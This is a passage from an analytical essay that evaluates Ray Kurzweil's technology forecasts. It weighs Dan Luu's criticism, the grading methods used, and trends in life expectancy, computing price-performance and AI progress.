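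Splitting predictions can also produce easy hits. Two consecutive statements for 2009 were that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads were "still predominantly conventional". A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first false and the second true, and wondered why they counted as two predictions when the second seemed only trivially true. Grading them separately adds a hit to what would otherwise be a single miss, even though the hit is only that intelligent roads had not been built everywhere.

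Splitting predictions into separate statements counted against Kurzweil on virtual reality. He expected that by 2019 a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, that people would use it for medical examinations and sex, and that they would often prefer it even when a human partner was nearby. The volunteers unanimously rejected three statements about this, all of which depend on the same missing technology. The Wikipedia list combines them into one item, so they can count as only one miss there.

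Graders also differ when they grade the same text. One LessWrong commenter regraded a sample that Armstrong had scored at 50 percent or more and got 10 to 20 percent. The commenter thought the scores differed mainly because Armstrong rated mostly right predictions "weakly true", while the commenter required every part to be basically right. The commenter added that Kurzweil would have done better if each sentence had been graded separately.

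### Bold predictions and missing baselines

Some of Kurzweil's defenders accept the low scores but think they are respectable for such daring forecasts. Someone whose bold predictions all came true ten years late would be graded wrong on every one, but would still have told people something useful. Luu agrees in principle, and says that 7 percent might not be bad if all the predictions had been as bold as unlimited life expectancy by 2011.

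Luu answers that the hits were not bold. Kurzweil was right that economic growth would continue without a global collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used, but Luu calls these safe predictions. The implant data he could find quickly showed a slow, linear rise from 1999 to 2019, so the prediction only required that trend to continue. Luu imagines two forecasters who make the same 40 boring bets and each win seven. One of them also makes 22 wild bets and loses them all. That forecaster has the lower success rate, and Luu doesn't think the wildness of the lost bets excuses it.

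This is a good reply to the defenders, but Luu did not sort the misses into bold and safe, so we can't tell from his grading how Kurzweil did on each kind. Strict grading may also have removed some of the bolder hits, such as the prediction that neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thinks people in 1999 would have dismissed that prediction. The commenter also thinks nobody could have foreseen the quality of speech recognition and machine translation in 2019 just by extending 1999 trends, and that Kurzweil was much better on software than on hardware or biology.

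Armstrong also defends some hits that seem obvious. He points out that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, so it was not certain that an underclass would still be an issue twenty years later. He calls the privacy prediction "truly non-trivial" for its time. He may well be right about privacy, but this is his own judgment, not a finding of the study. He had told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was and to count "People will breath oxygen", for example, as true, so their grades don't measure how difficult Kurzweil's hits were.

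When Arb Research graded old forecasts by three science fiction writers for Karnofsky, it also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend behind it. With ambiguous cases and near misses excluded, Isaac Asimov was right on 44 percent of his predictions overall and 48 percent of the difficult ones, those rated 4 or 5. Robert Heinlein was right on 32 percent overall but only 6 percent of the difficult ones, or one in 17. Luu considers Arb's grading too generous, and some of the difficulty ratings surely depend on hindsight. Even so, they show a large difference between two writers whose overall scores are not very far apart. None of the gradings of Kurzweil includes comparable difficulty ratings.

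The other graders didn't include rival forecasts from 1999 either. Armstrong wrote in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even 30 percent was much higher than chance, but when a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he replied that it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. He also suspects that most people's predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's. Scores from other forecasting studies don't help much. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), assessments of long-term technology forecasts are almost nonexistent, and in one of the few examples the assessors judged 13 of 18 predictions correct (72 percent). Without knowing how hard those predictions were, one can't say whether the forecasters were better than Kurzweil or only more cautious.

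Readers of Armstrong's first study suggested some comparisons. One proposed using a 1998 book of predictions by Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future psychically, as a control group. Another wanted to show non-experts a new set of Kurzweil's predictions, ask which ones they believed, and check the answers ten years later. A third had done something similar by accident. This reader had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out, marked in the margins whether each prediction seemed right, and now offered to look for the copy. The notes would show whether Kurzweil's correct predictions had seemed obvious to at least one reader at the time. However, the comparison would favor the reader, because judging a list of predictions is easier than coming up with one.

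## Why Luu thinks the predictions failed

Luu traces most of Kurzweil's misses to the assumption that growth would be exponential, and would keep speeding up, in nearly every field Kurzweil wrote about. Even the fields that did grow quickly fell behind his schedule. Luu also accuses him of "rounding up", by which he means repeatedly reading the data in whatever direction made growth look faster.

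### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each generation of tools helps build the next. He adds that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself increases. He calls the result double exponential growth.

If the computing speed that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade, growing 32-fold, and grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years. Under double exponential growth, the number of doublings per decade might itself double each decade, from 5 to 10 to 20. Speed per dollar would then grow about a millionfold in the third decade alone and about 34-billion-fold over the full thirty years.

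Kurzweil accepts the usual objection that no exponential lasts forever, but only for a single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. He expects a new method to take over each time, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He counts five methods in computing so far, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. He predicted that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow.

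His mathematical model has three quantities: computing power per dollar (V), knowledge of how to build computers (W) and spending on computing (N). Power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge grows with the total computing people buy, so dW/dt = bNV. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, V grows double exponentially. (Kurzweil made a slip in solving the equations, and the formula he wrote down grows more slowly than that, but the equations do lead where he said.)

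The first equation is the weak point because it assumes that each new piece of knowledge yields the same improvement. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since Kurzweil's 2005 book, objects that progress usually gets harder over time. Growth accelerates only if capabilities accumulate faster than difficulties. The essay also gives some evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. American productivity rose 112 percent between 1950 and 1984, but only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019.

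In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology", but by 2010 he had limited it to information technologies. He wrote that razors were not an information technology "(yet)", so their progression from one blade to two to four did not mean that eight-blade razors were coming. He did count medicine, because scientists could now read genomes and design treatments on computers. The limit makes the law more believable but harder to test, since Kurzweil decides when a field has become an information technology.

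### Life expectancy

Luu's main example is human life span, which Kurzweil called "another one of those exponential trends" in 2001. Kurzweil said life span was growing by "almost a half a year every year" and forecast from this that the yearly gain would pass one year by 2011. According to Luu, the gain at the time was only 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.1 in longer-lived groups and 0.3 worldwide.

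To reach 1.0 in ten years, a yearly gain of 0.5 has to double once, while a gain of 0.2 has to rise fivefold, which means doubling about every 4.3 years. The last column below shows when the gain would reach 1.0 if it doubled every decade, the rate at which Kurzweil thought progress in general was accelerating.

| Gain per year in 2001 | Rise needed | Doubling time needed to reach 1.0 by 2011 | Date if the gain doubles every decade |
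|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 2-fold | 10 years | 2011 |
| 0.3 years | 3.3-fold | 5.8 years | 2018 |
| 0.2 years | 5-fold | 4.3 years | 2024 |
| 0.1 years | 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2034 |

Rounding up therefore explains an error of seven years on the world figure and thirteen on the American one. It doesn't explain the whole failure, because the yearly gain has not doubled even once. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world life expectancy at 73.3 years, 8.4 years more than in 1995, a gain of about 0.3 years per year. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001, just under 79 in 2011 and about 79 in 2024. In the decade when Kurzweil expected the yearly gain to pass 1.0, the American gain stayed below 0.2, and then nearly stopped. The pandemic explains only part of this, since American life expectancy had already stalled before 2020.

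Luu also objects that much of the worldwide gain in life expectancy came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which is weak evidence of how long people can live. He criticizes Kurzweil, who likes to reason from graphs, for not plotting the data. Luu says a plot from 1950 onward shows a roughly straight line that tends to flatten.

Kurzweil's later account of past life expectancy is closer to Luu's. In 2010 Kurzweil described past medical progress as "linear, not exponential", and said life expectancy had risen from 37 to almost 80 in two hundred years. That is an average gain of about 0.2 years per year. He no longer claimed that past life spans had grown exponentially, but he kept his forecast and now based it on genetics.

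Luu also says that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than a year every year. On average, that was true over the period Luu's examples cover. The date moved 18 years in 15, from 2011 in the 2001 essay to 2029 in a 2016 prediction. It has moved more slowly since. Eitan Gefen's *In 2032 We Will Defeat Old Age* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, gives Kurzweil's date as 2032, three years later than in 2016. Hopewell's *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (2026) reports a looser version, in which ageing could stop being a one-way street within about a decade.

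### Has computing growth sped up?

Computing is the best case for the law. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous" calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to them:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

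The formula implies a doubling time of 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. Kurzweil expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second, as many as a human brain performs.

Luu thinks the curve came from selected points. He says Kurzweil took what looks like a cubic, fitted to silicon-era data and one much older point, and treated it as an exponential. This description doesn't match the 2001 chart, which includes many machines from before silicon and has a double exponential formula, so Luu may have had another chart in mind. Still, the 2001 chart plots famous machines, which are not a neutral sample.

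His objection about engineering is stronger. For decades, shrinking transistors had let designers run them faster without increasing the chip's power use per unit of area, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Around 2000, chip engineers expected this to end soon and the wires between transistors to become the bottleneck. Luu remembers undergraduate courses teaching this. He also remembers chipmakers briefly using methods that nobody expected to last to beat the industry's official roadmap, which made progress seem to accelerate. Kurzweil predicted the end of Moore's law but took it for granted that a replacement would arrive on time.

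In 2010 Kurzweil still described the growth as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential, with charts updated to 2008. He had some reason to, since his formula gives about 0.6 trillion calculations per second per $1,000 for 2009, and graphics cards were reaching that at peak speed. After that, hardware fell behind the curve. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a 2023 LessWrong post that defends Kurzweil's curve, lists $1,000 as buying between about 50 and 130 trillion low-precision operations per second. That is roughly a hundredfold gain in fourteen years, compared with about 18,000-fold under the formula. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds the same shortfall of two orders of magnitude in the data Kurzweil published in 2024.

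Several groups have measured how quickly performance per dollar grows. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now run most AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from 2007 to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025.

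| Source | What it measures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Computers up to 2008, instructions per second | 1.7 years |
| AI Impacts | Computers up to 2008, floating-point operations | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | GPUs in general | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | GPUs for machine learning | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 2.0 years |
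| Epoch AI | AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |

Doubling times have not shrunk as Kurzweil's formula requires. The measures differ too much for precise comparisons, but none gives a doubling time near 0.9 years, and the newest estimate is no shorter than the shortest one from 2008.

The LessWrong author argues that short-run estimates capture only one S-curve, and that a new kind of hardware could restore the old trend. His or her version of the curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years. The author expected roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030 if the curve held, and a tenfold gain if growth was exponential. So far, growth has almost exactly matched the tenfold pace. Epoch AI's data show that performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, whereas doubling every 0.93 years would have given nearly eightfold. Performance per dollar did grow at a rate of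 roughly one doubling per year once Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, but only after more than a year of almost no growth.

The investor Steve Jurvetson also keeps Kurzweil's chart up to date. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) claims that computing power per dollar doubled every year for 35 years. Kurzweil's formula gives 4 million calculations per second for 1988. If that figure had doubled every year, $1,000 would have bought about a thousand times more computing power in 2023 than it did. *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024) plots only record-setting machines and leaves out thousands below the line. One of its points is a prediction for 2026.

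Luu is right that double exponential growth did not happen, but ordinary exponential growth has survived the end of Dennard scaling better than his account suggests. Kurzweil was right that designers would find another way to improve chips when the old one stopped working. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips rose 68.7 percent a year, only a little slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. The launch prices of those chips rose 22.7 percent a year, so the gains per dollar were smaller.

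### Shallow knowledge, cure-alls and unlearned lessons

Luu also thinks that Kurzweil, like most futurists, has only a "cocktail party" understanding of many of his subjects. Chip scaling is a fair example, but speech recognition is a difficult case for Luu's explanation because Kurzweil had worked in the field, founding a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter. He still expected the machine by 1985 and most text to be dictated by 2009.

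Luu also accuses Kurzweil of treating technology as a cure for everything. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the annoyances of online shopping would gradually disappear as websites turned into virtual reality. Luu replies that companies can also use better technology to provide the same service more cheaply, or a worse one more cheaply still. Kurzweil is similarly optimistic about medicine in his article *Reinventing humanity*, where he predicts that genetics will correct the body's "obvious flaws" and that society will feel the full effects by 2020.

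Finally, Luu says that Kurzweil does not learn from his misses and keeps using the same method to make new predictions. By contrast, Steve Yegge, whom Luu scored at about 50 percent, thought that people had graded him too generously in a review of his predictions. Yegge also had years of inside knowledge from Amazon and Google. Luu also praises internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which became public through the legal case against the company. In them, Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and others foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The memos mostly set no deadlines, so Luu judged their general vision rather than calculating a score.

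This contrast is suggestive, but it can't show that expertise caused the success. Luu chose these people from memory, and people remember the experts who turned out to be right. His own counterexample is Steve Ballmer, who was also at Microsoft and just as well informed, but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share. A fair test would choose forecasters by what they knew at the time, before looking at their results.

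*Superforecasting*, which Luu read after writing nearly all of his post, gives him some independent support. In it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that people who apply one big idea to everything forecast badly. But Tetlock's best forecasters mostly made predictions outside their own fields, so his results support careful use of evidence more than they support deep expertise.

### AI progress since 2022

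Luu published his post two months before ChatGPT came out, and several of the technologies he called poor have since improved greatly. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that handles accents and background noise well, in the same month as the post. Apple added live translation to its AirPods in 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

None of this changes Luu's grades, which were for particular dates. Kurzweil had expected translating telephones and driverless cars by 2009, so he was more than a decade early. He was also wrong about how driverless cars would arrive, expecting them mostly on highways with help from sensors in the road. Waymo's cars rely on their own sensors and began on city streets, and the company opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025. Still, anyone who concluded from Luu's post that these technologies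 were fantasies would also have been wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* seems correct that Kurzweil was usually right about the direction and too optimistic about the pace.

A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Patrick Dixon, another futurist Luu graded, foresaw that phone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them. Kurzweil was right that reading DNA would become far cheaper, but life expectancy did not rise sharply as a result.

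With AI, by contrast, the result came without the trend that Kurzweil expected to produce it. In 2001 he predicted that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then work through all of the world's literature. That is a good rough description of how developers train language models, though his date was slightly early. But he thought the most compelling route to AI was to copy the design of the brain, which tiny robots would scan from inside by 2030, and he expected $1,000 computers to match the brain's capacity first.

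Developers instead bought enormous amounts of hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, a much larger increase than the 2.5-fold gain in performance per dollar. Software improved too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten every year. Kurzweil's model includes rising spending, so the AI boom fits it better than the hardware trend alone does, but spending can't keep growing this fast for long.

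Forecasts can also fail by being too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd was more bullish than most, but had still predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Todd reports that models reached 94 percent by September. By Todd's scoring, the public and superforecasters, the careful generalists Tetlock studied, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Luu would expect that order if inside knowledge helps, but extrapolating a trend over 18 months is much easier than over Kurzweil's ten or twenty years.

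Kurzweil has not moved his main dates. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps 2045 for the singularity and adds that exponential growth "does not imply infinity". According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the book makes no new numerical predictions about computing per dollar. He also stands by his decades-old forecast for around 2029, according to *Human intelligence could grow a millionfold by 2045* (2026), on the Hungarian site itmania.hu. He has bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by that year. When a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked AI experts when this would happen, the most popular answers were 25 and 50 years away. If a machine passes by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though computing per dollar fell far short of his predictions.
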